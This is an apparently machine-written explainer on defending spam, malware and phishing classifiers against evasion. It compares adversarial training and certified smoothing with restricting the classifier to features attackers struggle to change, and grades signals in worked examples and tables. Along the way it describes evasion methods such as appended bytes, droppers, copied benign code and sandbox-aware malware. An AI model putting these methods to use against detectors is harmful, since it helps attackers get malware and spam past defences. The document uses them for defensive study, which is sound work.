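# Robust features and robust models: defending a classifier by choosing inputs the attacker cannot easily control

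## How a classifier is evaded, and two ways to defend it

Spam filters, malware scanners and abuse detectors are classifiers that sort objects, such as emails or executable files, as harmless or malicious. Many learn to do this from labelled examples. Attackers write much of the input to these classifiers. A spammer, for example, writes the message and subject line and can change both after a failed attempt. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious object after the classifier has been trained, so that the classifier labels it harmless.

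A defender can protect a classifier in two broad ways. One is to make a robust model, which keeps its decision when an attacker manipulates its inputs. The other is to restrict the classifier's inputs to things the attacker cannot easily change. A defender can do both at once, but the two defenses fail in different ways because of how a classifier gets from an object to a decision.

### From an object to a decision

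A learned classifier works on numbers, so the object must first be turned into a list of them. A signal is anything measurable about an object, its sender or its behaviour. A feature is a signal encoded as a value the classifier reads, and feature extraction is the step that computes these values. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) turns each Windows program into 2,381 numbers with EMBER, a public tool and dataset for malware research. The numbers include how often each byte value occurs in the file, statistics about its text strings, the properties of its sections and the libraries it imports. All of these are static features, meaning that software can read them from the file without running it. Drebin, the standard feature set for Android apps, is cruder. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a very long row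 of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app contains a given permission, system call, network address or similar item.

The classifier then computes a score from the list and compares it with a threshold. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, write φ for the extraction step, f for the classifier and τ for the threshold, so a program P counts as malicious when f(φ(P)) ≥ τ. The score depends on P only through φ(P), so an attacker cannot directly change the score by altering something the designer left out of φ.

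Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, so a detection rate is hard to interpret on its own. A common remedy is to fix the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless files wrongly flagged, set the threshold to match, and report the detection rate, which is the share of malicious files caught at that threshold. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 files are malicious and the allowed false-positive rate is 1%. The threshold is then set so that 90 of the 9,000 harmless files score above it. If 900 of the malicious files also score above it, the detection rate is 90%, and about one alarm in eleven is false. If only ten of the 10,000 files were malicious, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms while catching nine malicious files.

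These figures measure clean performance, which is how well the classifier does when nobody is manipulating its inputs. To measure performance under attack, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of previously detected malicious objects that an attack gets past the classifier. A classifier can have good clean performance and still have a high attack success rate. McFadden and colleagues built REPLICANT, an automated attack that receives only the target's verdict on each attempt, not its score. Its success rate averaged 78.8% across seven Android detectors and three feature sets.

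### Changing the numbers and changing the file

An attacker can plan evasion in the feature space, which contains the lists of values, or in the problem space, which contains the real objects, such as emails and programs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out how the two relate in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. In feature space, the attacker searches for a change δ to the list x such that the classifier classifies x + δ as harmless, typically by following the slope of the score downhill. For an image, finding δ is nearly enough, because the attacker can set each pixel independently and the result is still a picture.

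When the input is a program, an attacker who has found a suitable list of numbers still needs a working file that produces it, and feature extraction cannot simply be reversed to create one. Changing a Drebin entry from 0 to 1 means adding real code or a real permission, while changing one from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs to work. Even an addition rarely changes only one entry. A new system call, for example, needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which leave their own traces in the list. Pierazzi and colleagues call these traces side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally cannot compute their effect in advance.

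The same work sets out four constraints that any attack on real objects has to meet. The attacker has only certain transformations available, and may be able to add code to a program but not remove any. The altered object must preserve its function, so that ransomware still encrypts the disk. No general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so in practice both versions must pass a set of tests. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, the cleaning that a defender may apply before running the learned model, such as stripping out code that never runs. This last constraint rules out many attacks. One earlier attack on Android detectors only added entries to the manifest, the file that lists the permissions an app requests, and a check for unused permissions is enough to remove them.

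An attack on real objects can succeed only if an attack in feature space can succeed within the limits that the constraints impose. Defenders can therefore rule out evasion by showing that no list of feature values within those limits would be classified as harmless. Finding such a list doesn't guarantee that a real attack exists, because there may be no working program with those values.

However, the four constraints alone give a classifier little protection. Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack that respects all of them by copying pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. The attack is additive, meaning that it removes nothing from the malicious app, so the malicious function is left intact. On a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, it evaded both the classifier built on Drebin and a version that other researchers had hardened by spreading the weight over more features. Producing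 an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

None of the four constraints requires the change to be small, though that requirement is standard in image research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for it. People decide what a picture shows, so a picture altered beyond recognition loses its original label. People also often see the same images as the machine, so heavy noise would reveal the attack. Gimenez and colleagues describe a similar limit for a forged bank email, where the attacker wants the filter to miss the copied logo but needs the logo to look genuine to the customer.

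Nasr and colleagues count the bytes an attacker changes as a rough measure of how hard an attack is, though they see no reason why changing a hundred bytes should be more obvious than changing ten. People don't look at a program's bytes, and a file that still steals the password after a thousand bytes have changed is still malware. They studied Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead it in 90% of cases. Against the hardened model that Google has since deployed, a well-resourced attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The new model therefore makes attacks much harder, which was the stated aim, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is free to change more bytes.

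### Hardening the model

Adversarial training is the best-established way to harden a classifier. The defender generates manipulated examples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. In the full form of the method, an inner search finds the permitted change to each training object that most raises the classifier's error, and an outer step adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed objects. The protection depends on which changes the training permits. McFadden and colleagues trained Android detectors against their own attack and brought the success rate of two attacks, both with full access to the model, below 17%. When they trained against the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues instead, the model was over five times more vulnerable to the new one. Protection also weakened as they gave the attacker kinds of change that the training had not covered. For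 Windows files, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial samples to the training data lowered evasion rates on both datasets tested, although many of those samples could fool only the less robust classifiers.

Certified smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, whereas the evidence for adversarial training comes only from tests. The defender makes many randomly corrupted copies of an input, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large, a small change to the input cannot shift enough votes to overturn it, and the defender can calculate a radius within which the verdict will hold. Giri and colleagues sort their 2,381 features into groups of about 50, blank out a fifth of the groups at random, add noise to a tenth of the remaining features, and take 50 such votes on each file. The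 guarantee covers changes up to a certain distance in feature space. Gimenez and colleagues object that the attacker needs the program to work but has no reason to stay within any distance. They add that an earlier use of smoothing on Windows malware significantly lowered the detector's accuracy. The objection about distance is weaker when the guarantee covers changes that attackers actually make. For example, one scheme that Giri and colleagues review certifies against bytes patched into a file or appended to it, though its guarantee does not extend to other kinds of change.

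### Restricting what the model reads

The other defence changes φ and can leave f unchanged. The designer keeps only the signals whose values the attacker cannot easily change in the direction that helps evasion. The following sections call these signals "robust features". If the classifier never uses the wording of a message, the designer does not have to foresee how an attacker would disguise it. The designer does have to judge correctly that the remaining signals are hard to control, and only an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, seriously tests that judgement. A signal that the attacker could fake may still separate harmless from malicious objects very well as long as nobody fakes it, and dropping it then reduces clean performance.

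Gimenez and colleagues favour this general direction because they think a designer should address evasion in the feature mapping as well as in the classifier. But for static malware detection, they call the plan of reading only hard-to-change features moot, because an attacker can shift almost any static feature at least partly by bloating the file with useless sections or system calls. They instead choose features that the attacker can raise but not lower, and pair them with a monotone classifier, one whose suspicion score never falls when a feature value rises. Padding the file therefore cannot make it look less suspicious. Their hand-picked set has 40 features, compared with the thousands in EMBER. Their objection is to relying on features read from a file that the attacker wrote entirely, which leaves open whether the plan could work with signals that arise elsewhere, such as how a message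 reaches its recipient or what a program does when it runs.

### Two meanings of "robust feature"

Readers from machine learning will know "robust feature" in another sense, as a pattern that a neural network learns from raw data, usually images, and that stays informative when someone alters the pixels slightly. No designer chooses the pattern, and its robustness is measured by the size of the change it withstands, not by how difficult the change is for an attacker to make.

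That usage comes largely from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes can fool networks because networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the right answer but are easy to reverse. They altered training images imperceptibly until a standard network took them for another class, relabelled them as that class and trained a new network on the result. Although the labels looked wrong to a person, the new network scored 63.3% on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, against 95.3% after normal training, so the faint patterns must carry real information. They also built a training set restricted to the patterns that a hardened network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. This second finding has held up less well. In *Adversarial Examples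 Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such networks were largely non-robust under stronger attacks, and that the faint patterns were much less useful to methods that learn without labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result, but their network trained on the "robust" set kept only 2.0% accuracy under an attack that left an adversarially trained one with 61.6%. They also distinguish a second kind of adversarial example, which exploits a flaw specific to one network and no predictive pattern; the 2019 paper had allowed for that possibility. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead suspect that features interfere with each other when a network packs in more of them than it has neurons. They see no consensus on the mechanism.

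Crawford and colleagues' explanation for the 2.0% shows the practical difference between the two senses. A network that receives pixels can combine them into brittle patterns again, whatever patterns the makers of the training set had in mind, but a spam filter that never receives a message's text cannot learn to depend on its wording. The filter can still rely too heavily on some other input that the spammer turns out to control.

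## Why removing an input can protect better than hardening the model

### The cheapest evasion

An attacker can usually disguise a malicious object in several ways, some much cheaper than others. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied evasion as a search for a cheap disguise that works. Write x for the original list of feature values, x′ for a changed list and a(x, x′) for what the change costs the attacker. With f for the score and τ for the threshold, as before, the attacker's task is to

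minimise a(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < τ.

The lowest cost that satisfies the condition measures how well the classifier resists this attacker. Evasion becomes unprofitable once that cost exceeds what the spam or malware would earn.

A hypothetical spam filter adds up points and flags every message that scores 3 or more. Each spammy word or link adds 2 points, a sender with no history adds 3, and each "good" word, one common in honest mail, subtracts 0.5. A message with two spammy items from a new sender scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Adding eight good words lowers the score to 3, which the filter still flags, but a ninth lowers it to 2.5 and the message gets through.

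Suppose that adding a good word takes the spammer 1 unit of effort, disguising a spammy item takes 5, and getting an account with an honest history takes 200. The nine good words then take 9 units. Disguising both spammy items and adding one good word would also bring the score to 2.5, but would take 11. Because the score is a sum, the spammer can compare these changes by how many points each removes per unit of effort: 0.5 for a good word, 0.4 for a disguised item and 0.015 for the account.

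Keeping the filter's weights secret is weak protection against a spammer who can test messages freely. Lowd and Meek gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and demonstrated them on real spam data. A linear classifier adds up weighted features, as this filter does. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends their results to classifiers for which either the harmless or the malicious region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. By submitting test objects, an attacker can find close to the smallest change that makes a malicious object pass as harmless, without reconstructing the boundary between the regions. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features.

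### Changing the weights and removing the input

Hardening changes f. Suppose retraining the filter on spam padded with good words shrinks the weight of a good word from −0.5 to −0.1. Padding alone now takes 41 words instead of nine. But the spammer can switch to disguising both spammy items and adding one good word, which gives a score of 2.9 and still costs 11. Retraining therefore makes padding alone more than four times as costly, but raises the cost of evasion only from 9 to 11.

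Now suppose the defender keeps only the sender's history. The spam scores 3, so the filter flags it no matter how many words the spammer adds. To evade the filter, the spammer has to obtain an account with an honest history, which costs 200.

Gimenez and colleagues give a definition of robustness that makes the difference precise. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and call a program P′ reachable from P if the attacker can turn P into P′ by applying transformations from M, as many as it takes. A classifier f is robust against M if, for every program P and every P′ reachable from it,

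f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

Once a robust classifier flags a program as malicious, no sequence of permitted changes, however large, can change that verdict to harmless. Permitted changes may still turn a harmless verdict into a malicious one, and robustness does not help with malware that the classifier missed from the start.

If nothing in M alters any feature, the classifier is robust. Every reachable P′ has φ(P′) = φ(P), so f(φ(P′)) = f(φ(P)) and the verdict stays the same. This holds for any f, whether it is a weighted sum, a set of decision trees or a neural network.

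The same reasoning applies when each feature change has a price. An attacker must change at least one feature to evade the classifier, so evasion costs at least as much as the least expensive change. This minimum is the same for every classifier that uses those features. In the example, it is 1 when the filter uses everything, because adding one word changes the list, and 200 when the filter uses only the sender's history. The defender can retrain or replace the classifier without losing that protection. A hardened model's resistance, by contrast, depends on its specific weights, so the defender has to test or certify it again after retraining.

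The condition covers every feature, including those that depend indirectly on the removed input. If the restricted filter also used message length, added words would affect the score again.

### When one extra feature is enough

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, reached a related result from a different starting point. They compare a classifier with an "oracle", the process that determines the true label. For a photograph the oracle is a person, and for a PDF file it can be a virtual machine that opens the file and records its behavior. Both the classifier and the oracle extract features from an input and use them to choose a label. Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives two inputs the same label when the oracle does so and the inputs are close together in the oracle's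 feature space. "Almost always" means with probability above 1 − η, and "close" means at a distance below δ, where η and δ are small constants.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a classifier which uses all of the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is. In their example, the oracle needs one feature and the classifier also uses a second, correlated one. The classifier labels every test input correctly, but an attacker can move an input along the second feature until it crosses the classifier's boundary, while its position in the oracle's space hardly changes. A spammer does this by adding words in a font too small for the recipient to notice. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier attack that always evaded two learned detectors of malicious PDF files, which used superficial features such as whether the file had a long comment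 section.

The result depends on several assumptions. The classifier must be continuous almost everywhere, which here means that a small enough change in its features almost never changes the label. The oracle must make no errors, and its features must form a strict subset of the classifier's. Both distances must be norms, a family of measures that includes ordinary straight-line distance.

Even with these assumptions, the formal statement seems too strong. In the proof, Wang and colleagues infer that two inputs get different labels because they lie far apart in the classifier's feature space. But continuity guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label, and distant inputs may share a label too. One counterexample is a classifier that gives the extra feature zero weight. Another is a classifier that labels everything malicious, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong-robust but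 useless. In their abstract, they say more cautiously that one unnecessary feature *can* destroy robustness. This is correct, and it happens when the verdict depends on the feature and the attacker can move it far enough, as with the good words in the spam filter.

Unnecessary features also aren't always the ones the attacker controls. A person can recognise the example spam without knowing the sender's history, so the theory counts the history as unnecessary, even though it costs 200 to fake. The person does need the wording, which the spammer can rewrite at will. The theory ignores the cost of changing a feature, so a defender can't use it to decide which features to drop.

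### Why training does not make removal redundant

One objection to removing inputs is that it is a crude form of hardening. A good enough training method could give the good words zero weight by itself and still use them wherever they are informative, so a defender who deletes them by hand discards information that a better-trained model would use correctly.

Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, argue that learning alone won't make a classifier robust. They attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and is designed to learn which bytes matter. They trained it on half of a collection of 13,195 files, and it caught about 85% of the malware in the other half on average. They then appended up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious files, where extra bytes don't affect how the program runs. Random bytes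 had little effect. Bytes chosen using the gradient of the network's score let the malware evade detection in 60% of cases, although they made up less than 1% of the input.

The network had learned to use bytes that any attacker can write. Kolosnjaji and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms don't find information that reliably marks malware and is hard to manipulate unless the designer supplies suitable training examples or builds in knowledge of which bytes an attacker can alter. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label. If the training data contains no files padded by attackers, bytes at the end of a file can be as useful for prediction as any others.

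Kolosnjaji and colleagues tested one network, which is weak evidence for a claim about learning algorithms in general, and they describe their evidence as preliminary. They also note that they used fewer files than MalConv's designers and half the input length, both of which may have made evasion easier. But their attack relied on bytes at the end of a file, which affected the network's score much less than bytes near the start, and this made evasion harder.

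Their conclusion does not rule out training on examples of attacks, and Gimenez and colleagues later used such examples to pick out resistant features automatically. But, as with adversarial training, the examples cover only what those particular attacks can change. If a defender already knows that attackers can append bytes, removing those bytes is more direct. Kolosnjaji and colleagues point out that simple appending is detectable from the file's header or section table, so software could cut off the surplus bytes before any classifier reads them. This would stop the attack whatever the network had learned, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who adds a new section that the program never uses or overwrites information kept only for debugging.

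### How much detection is worth giving up

Dropping a feature can lower detection of unmanipulated malicious objects, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how many attackers adapt to the classifier. Suppose a classifier with all the features catches 95% of malicious objects when nobody manipulates them and 20% when attackers do. A restricted classifier, with its threshold set for the same false-positive rate, catches 85% in both cases. If a share q of the malicious objects comes from attackers who adapt, the full classifier catches (95 − 75q)%. The restricted classifier therefore catches more when q exceeds 10/75, or about 13%.

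The assumption that attacks have no effect on the restricted set may be optimistic. If the detection rate with that set falls to 75% under attack, the equation becomes 95 − 75q = 85 − 10q, and the break-even share rises only to about 15%. The table gives the detection rates in these invented cases.

| Share of malicious objects adapted to the filter | All features | Restricted, unaffected by attack | Restricted, 75% under attack |
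|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 85% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 85% | 80% |
| 100% | 20% | 85% | 75% |

The break-even share of adapted objects is the detection lost without attacks by restricting the inputs, divided by the sum of that loss and the detection gained under attack. This share changes little if the restricted set gets somewhat worse under attack, because the full classifier does so badly there. A hardened classifier is harder to beat. Suppose it detected 93% of objects without attacks and 70% under attack, while the restricted set detected 85% without attacks. If the restricted set still detected 85% under attack, it would detect more overall only once attackers had adapted about 35% of the objects. If it fell to 75% under attack, they would have to adapt about 62%.

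Hardening can achieve gains of about that size, at least on images. Wang and colleagues trained a network to produce nearly the same internal features for a picture and a slightly noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 10 on a scale of 255 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from about 94% to 21%. The hardened network started at the same accuracy and fell to 66%. The attack took a single step along the slope of the network's error, so an attack that takes more steps would probably lower accuracy further. The hardened network's accuracy also kept falling as the pixel changes got larger.

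The share q is hard to estimate and is unlikely to stay fixed. It is a share of objects rather than attackers, so one adaptive spammer who sends half of all spam contributes 0.5 to q. A filter that is easy to evade gives more spammers a reason to adapt, and a working disguise is easy to copy. A defender who measures q before deploying a filter may therefore underestimate q.

### Honest people who look like attackers

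A spam filter that uses only the sender's history treats all new senders alike, so it gives an honest newcomer 3 points and flags the message. If the filter reads everything, a single good word lowers that score to 2.5 and the message gets through, but good words also let spam through.

This affects the break-even calculation, which assumes equal false-positive rates. Suppose 300 of 10,000 honest messages come from new senders. The restricted filter flags all 300, a false-positive rate of 3%. If the defender allows only 1%, changing the threshold doesn't help, because a filter with a single yes-or-no signal can only flag all newcomers or none. The defender would need more signals that separate honest newcomers from spammers and that spammers can't easily copy.

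Two filters with the same overall false positive rate can block different people's messages. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of 10,000 legitimate messages, and all 100 errors fall on the 300 messages from newcomers. Newcomers lose a third of their messages, while established senders lose none. Newcomers can do little about this, because a signal that an attacker can't easily change is often hard for an honest person to change too. Someone writing from a new address can quickly reword a message but can't produce a year of past correspondence. A defender should therefore measure false positives separately for groups such as newcomers before accepting a restricted set of inputs.

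### When almost every feature can be changed

In static malware detection, it is doubtful that a defender can find inputs the attacker cannot easily control, since Gimenez and colleagues object that an attacker can alter almost any feature. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that support this objection. An attacker can append bytes or text strings from harmless programs to a malicious file. An attacker can also hide the whole file inside a dropper, a harmless-looking program that unpacks the malware when it runs. This replaces every feature at once, because the classifier inspects the dropper instead of the malware.

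Some features resist one of these attacks but not others. Appending bytes to a program doesn't change its control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which its code can run, but malware authors can rearrange the graph to resemble that of legitimate software. Ceschin and colleagues therefore want designers to judge a feature against the attacks likely in a particular setting. For example, appending data is less of a threat where someone checks each file against the publisher's signature. They also think both the features and the model need to be robust.

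The objection is largely right for features that no attacker can change at all. It is weaker when some features are harder to change than others, as in the minimum-cost formulation, because an attacker who can alter a feature "at least partially" may be unable to alter it enough, or in the useful direction. Gimenez and colleagues themselves observe that some transformations are harder than others. Standard tools add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing a statically imported function requires the source code. Someone who buys ready-made malware may not have that code, and so may be unable to change a feature that the malware's author could change easily.

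## Grading signals by how hard they are for an attacker to change

Attackers can change most signals with some effort, so a defender who wants to restrict a classifier's inputs has to grade signals by how hard they are to change. Each grade applies only to an attacker with particular tools and access, and it considers only changes that push the classifier towards a harmless verdict. A defender can grade each candidate signal by asking five questions about it.

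### Five questions about a signal

How hard a signal is for an attacker to change depends on who determines its value. The attacker writes the words of a spam message, but a registry sets the creation date of a web domain, and the recipient's mail server writes its own log of earlier messages. The party that records a value may not be the one that determines it. A security company may keep an independent record of how often a domain's network addresses change, but the domain's owner makes those changes and can make more of them.

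A feature can be robust even when the attacker controls it, as long as changing it would stop the attack from working. Ransomware, for example, has to open and overwrite the victim's files, so its author cannot remove that behaviour. Such a feature is useful only if most harmless objects lack it, and some harmless programs, such as backup software, also access a great many files.

One criterion for grading a signal is whether the attacker can move its value in only one direction. A count of suspicious items in a program is often easy to raise and hard to lower, which makes it a good input for a monotone classifier.

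The defender should estimate how much money, time or profit an attacker would lose by making a change that helps evade the classifier. A spammer who sends a thousand messages a day instead of a million to avoid attention spends no extra money but reaches far fewer people. The defender should also work out the cost per malicious object. If an account with an honest history costs $200 and sends 10,000 messages before anyone blocks it, the disguise costs two cents per message.

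A signal is easier to manipulate if an attacker can falsify the measurement without changing the underlying fact. For example, malware that recognises a sandbox can behave harmlessly while the sandbox is recording, and a spammer can forge a sender's address if the receiving server does not verify it.

A signal is only as hard to change as the easiest way around it, so a signal that does well on four criteria can still be weak if it does badly on a fifth. For example, an attacker cannot backdate a domain's registration but may be able to get the use of an old domain by breaking into a site that has existed for years.

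The table applies the questions to eight signals, for an attacker who has ready-made tools but not the malware's source code. The entries are judgements about how each system works, not measurements of how hard each signal is to change.

| Signal | Who determines it | Does the attack need it? | Easy direction | Cost of a useful change | How to falsify it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in an email | Attacker | Only the offer or link | Either | Minutes | Text the reader can't see | Weak |
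| Recipient's past exchanges with the sender | Sender and recipient | No | Up, slowly | Months, or a hijacked account | Forged sender address | Strong if the server verifies the address |
| Creation date of a linked domain | Registry | No | Neither | An old domain, or a break-in | Link through another, older site | Medium |
| Number of network addresses of a linked domain | Attacker | At least one | Either | A few extra addresses | No need | Weak |
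| Bytes appended to a Windows program | Attacker | No | Up | Almost nothing | No need | Weak |
| Functions a Windows program imports | Attacker | Some of them | Up | Low to add, high to remove | Dropper that hides the real program | Medium without a dropper |
| Objects that start a script in a PDF | Attacker | Yes, if the attack is a script | Up | Loss of the attack | File that scanner and reader interpret differently | Strong for script attacks |
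| Files a program encrypts when run | Attacker | Yes, for ransomware | Up | Loss of the attack | Staying idle in a sandbox | Strong if the program runs normally |

The attacker determines six of the eight values, but two of those six are still among the strongest signals because the attack depends on them. A rule that excluded everything the attacker writes would discard these two signals.

### An earlier grading of web domains

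In *Less is More*, Hajaj, Hason and colleagues (2020) graded nine features commonly used to detect malicious web domains. They trained a neural network on 5,345 harmless addresses from a list of popular sites and 1,356 malicious ones. Then they changed one feature at a time in the malicious examples to see how far detection fell, and considered how hard each change would be for an attacker.

They classed five features as non-robust. These included the length of the domain name, since an attacker can buy a name of any length, and the number of network addresses, since an attacker can add more to the domain's records. They classed two measures of age as semi-robust, because the attacker would have to find and buy an old domain. The two features they classed as robust were the longest run of repeated characters in the name and the average "time to live", which is how long other computers may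 store the domain's address before looking it up again.

Both features classed as robust are weak by the questions above. The domain's owner sets the time to live and can change it freely. Hajaj and colleagues call its average robust because changing it hardly affected their network's classifications, but another network might rely on it more. The average may also have had little effect because it carries little information. It was about 7,600 seconds for harmless domains and 8,000 for malicious ones. The attacker also chooses the domain name, and shortening a run of three repeated characters lowered detection considerably. Hajaj and colleagues kept that feature because the longest run in malicious names already averaged only 1.46 characters.

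How easily an attacker can change a domain's age depends on how the age is measured. Hajaj and colleagues count a domain's lifetime from its creation to its expiry. Someone who registers a new .com name can pay for ten years in advance, which immediately gives it a lifetime close to the 11-year average for harmless domains. Their other measure runs from creation to the latest update of the registration record, so paying in advance does not raise it.

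Keeping only the four robust and semi-robust features had mixed effects on clean performance. Hajaj and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious domains caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | F1, all nine features | F1, four features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.2% | 49.4% |
| Support vector machine | 91.4% | 69.9% |
| Extreme learning machine | 92.9% | 95.8% |
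| Neural network | 90.2% | 88.8% |

The abstract includes only the one improvement. All of these comparisons use unmanipulated data, so they show how much the restriction reduces performance but not how much protection it provides.

Hajaj and colleagues then designed four new features and added them to the restricted set, which raised the neural network's score to 98.4%. One is the time left before a site's security certificate expires. They argue that an attacker who applied for a certificate would lose anonymity, because the issuer checks the applicant's identity. But issuers now give away certificates after checking only that the applicant controls the domain, so this feature deserves a lower grade than Hajaj and colleagues gave it.

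### Features the attack cannot do without

Researchers can test on real files whether an attack needs a feature. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion* with SL2013, a classifier that detects malicious PDFs from their structure. A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and SL2013 records whether each of 6,087 particular paths through these references is present. One path leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. SL2013 was 99.8% accurate on unmanipulated files.

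Tong and colleagues attacked the classifier SL2013 with EvadeML, an existing program that rewrites real PDFs. EvadeML starts with a malicious file and randomly deletes, inserts or swaps objects, using material from three harmless files. It opens each variant in a sandbox to check that the file still behaves maliciously, and gets the classifier's score for it. It then selects promising variants and changes them again. EvadeML got about 84% of the malicious files past SL2013.

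Adversarial training on these files took ten rounds of attack and retraining over several days, after which the classifier correctly labelled 96% of EvadeML's files. A faster method changes the list of feature values directly instead of using real files, but a classifier retrained on those artificial examples correctly labelled only about 60% of EvadeML's files. Treating some features as harder for an attacker to change than others did not solve the problem.

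Tong and colleagues found that the artificial attacks were too powerful because they changed features that stayed the same in EvadeML's files. They call these features "conserved", a term from biology for the parts of a virus that stay the same as it evolves. To find them, they look for features that remain essentially unchanged when an automated attack produces evasive files that still work. This is informative because the sandbox rejects any variant whose changes have broken the attack. The artificial examples had no such check. They were labeled malicious even when they lacked the conserved features, so training on them probably taught the classifier to rely less on evidence that the attacker could not remove.

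A classifier that used only eight of the conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack. Its AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, was just over 94%, compared with more than 99.9% for SL2013. This drop matters most when the defender can tolerate few false alarms, and Tong and colleagues call it the key limitation. A malicious PDF may need a feature that many harmless PDFs also have.

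In their other approach, they kept all the features and went back to the fast artificial attacks, but did not let those attacks change the conserved features. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 94% of EvadeML's files, and its AUC stayed close to SL2013's. Knowing which features an attack depends on therefore helped even when the other features were kept.

The evidence comes from one attack program, EvadeML, and 100 malicious files held back for testing. EvadeML can only delete, insert and swap objects, so "conserved" means that these files needed the feature when changed in these ways. An attacker who exploited a different flaw in the PDF reader might not need the same features.

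### Features that move together

Grading features one at a time can make evasion look easier than it is. Tong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that treats few scripts and a large file size as signs of a harmless PDF. Deleting scripts makes a malicious PDF look more harmless on the first feature, but it also shrinks the file, which makes it look more suspicious on the second. The attacker can then pad the file, so the link between the features adds a step but doesn't prevent evasion.

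Some combinations of feature values are impossible. For instance, only TCP traffic can carry TCP flags. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured how often attacks produce such combinations in data on network intrusion and phishing. Their method starts with every possible rule about which values can occur together and discards each rule that a real example breaks. It then adjusts the attacker's examples until they obey the remaining rules or exceed a limit on how much they may change.

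Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the examples from standard attack methods broke at least one rule, and that enforcing the rules raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Both figures are maximums, so a typical effect may be smaller. Rules learned from data can also exclude combinations that are rare but possible, so the researchers used the most permissive set of rules their method could learn to avoid underestimating the attacker.

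Links between features can also help an attacker, since one easy action may change many of them at once. For example, appending a block of zero bytes to a program raises the share of zeros in the file and lowers the share of every other byte value present.

### Seventeen features or nearly all of them

Researchers disagree about how many features of a Windows program an attacker can change. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) treat only 17 of 2,381 features as modifiable, a count they take from an earlier study of attacks on malware classifiers. Gimenez and colleagues think an attacker can change almost any static feature at least partly.

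Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a change. Yang and colleagues require that the altered program still work and its file format remain valid, and they assume that the attacker can raise feature values but not lower them. Their attack applies one set of changes to every malicious program, so it needs features that it can raise by a chosen amount in any file. The byte shares in the example above are a poor fit because one edit changes up to 256 of them, the attacker cannot set each one separately, and most of them fall. But an attacker can change all of them if any movement counts as a change.

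For Android apps, Yang and colleagues make the opposite assumption and let the attacker add any of the 16,978 features. Each feature records whether an app contains some component, so in principle the attacker only has to add that component. This gives the attacker more freedom than they would have in practice, given the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. The attacker can modify 100% of the features in the Android half of the study and 0.7% in the other half, and much of that gap comes from the difference in assumptions.

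How many features an attacker can change also depends on their tools and access. An attacker who can rebuild the program from its source code can change more than those 17 features, and a dropper replaces all 2,381 values at once.

The low count is useful for designing an attack that works on real files, but it is a poor basis for choosing inputs because it doesn't show that the other 2,364 features are robust. A defender who tested a classifier only against changes to those 17 features could badly overestimate its resistance to attack.

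### Measuring the cost of a change

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, object to simply including or excluding features based on whether people can manipulate them. They argue that this treats included features as impossible to manipulate and excluded ones as effortless to manipulate, when people can change most behaviour with some effort. They measured how hard behaviours were to change in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and built those measurements into the model.

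The experiment imitated lenders who use phone records to decide who gets credit. Participants in Nairobi installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of how they used their phones. In some weeks they received a flat payment whatever they did, which revealed their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

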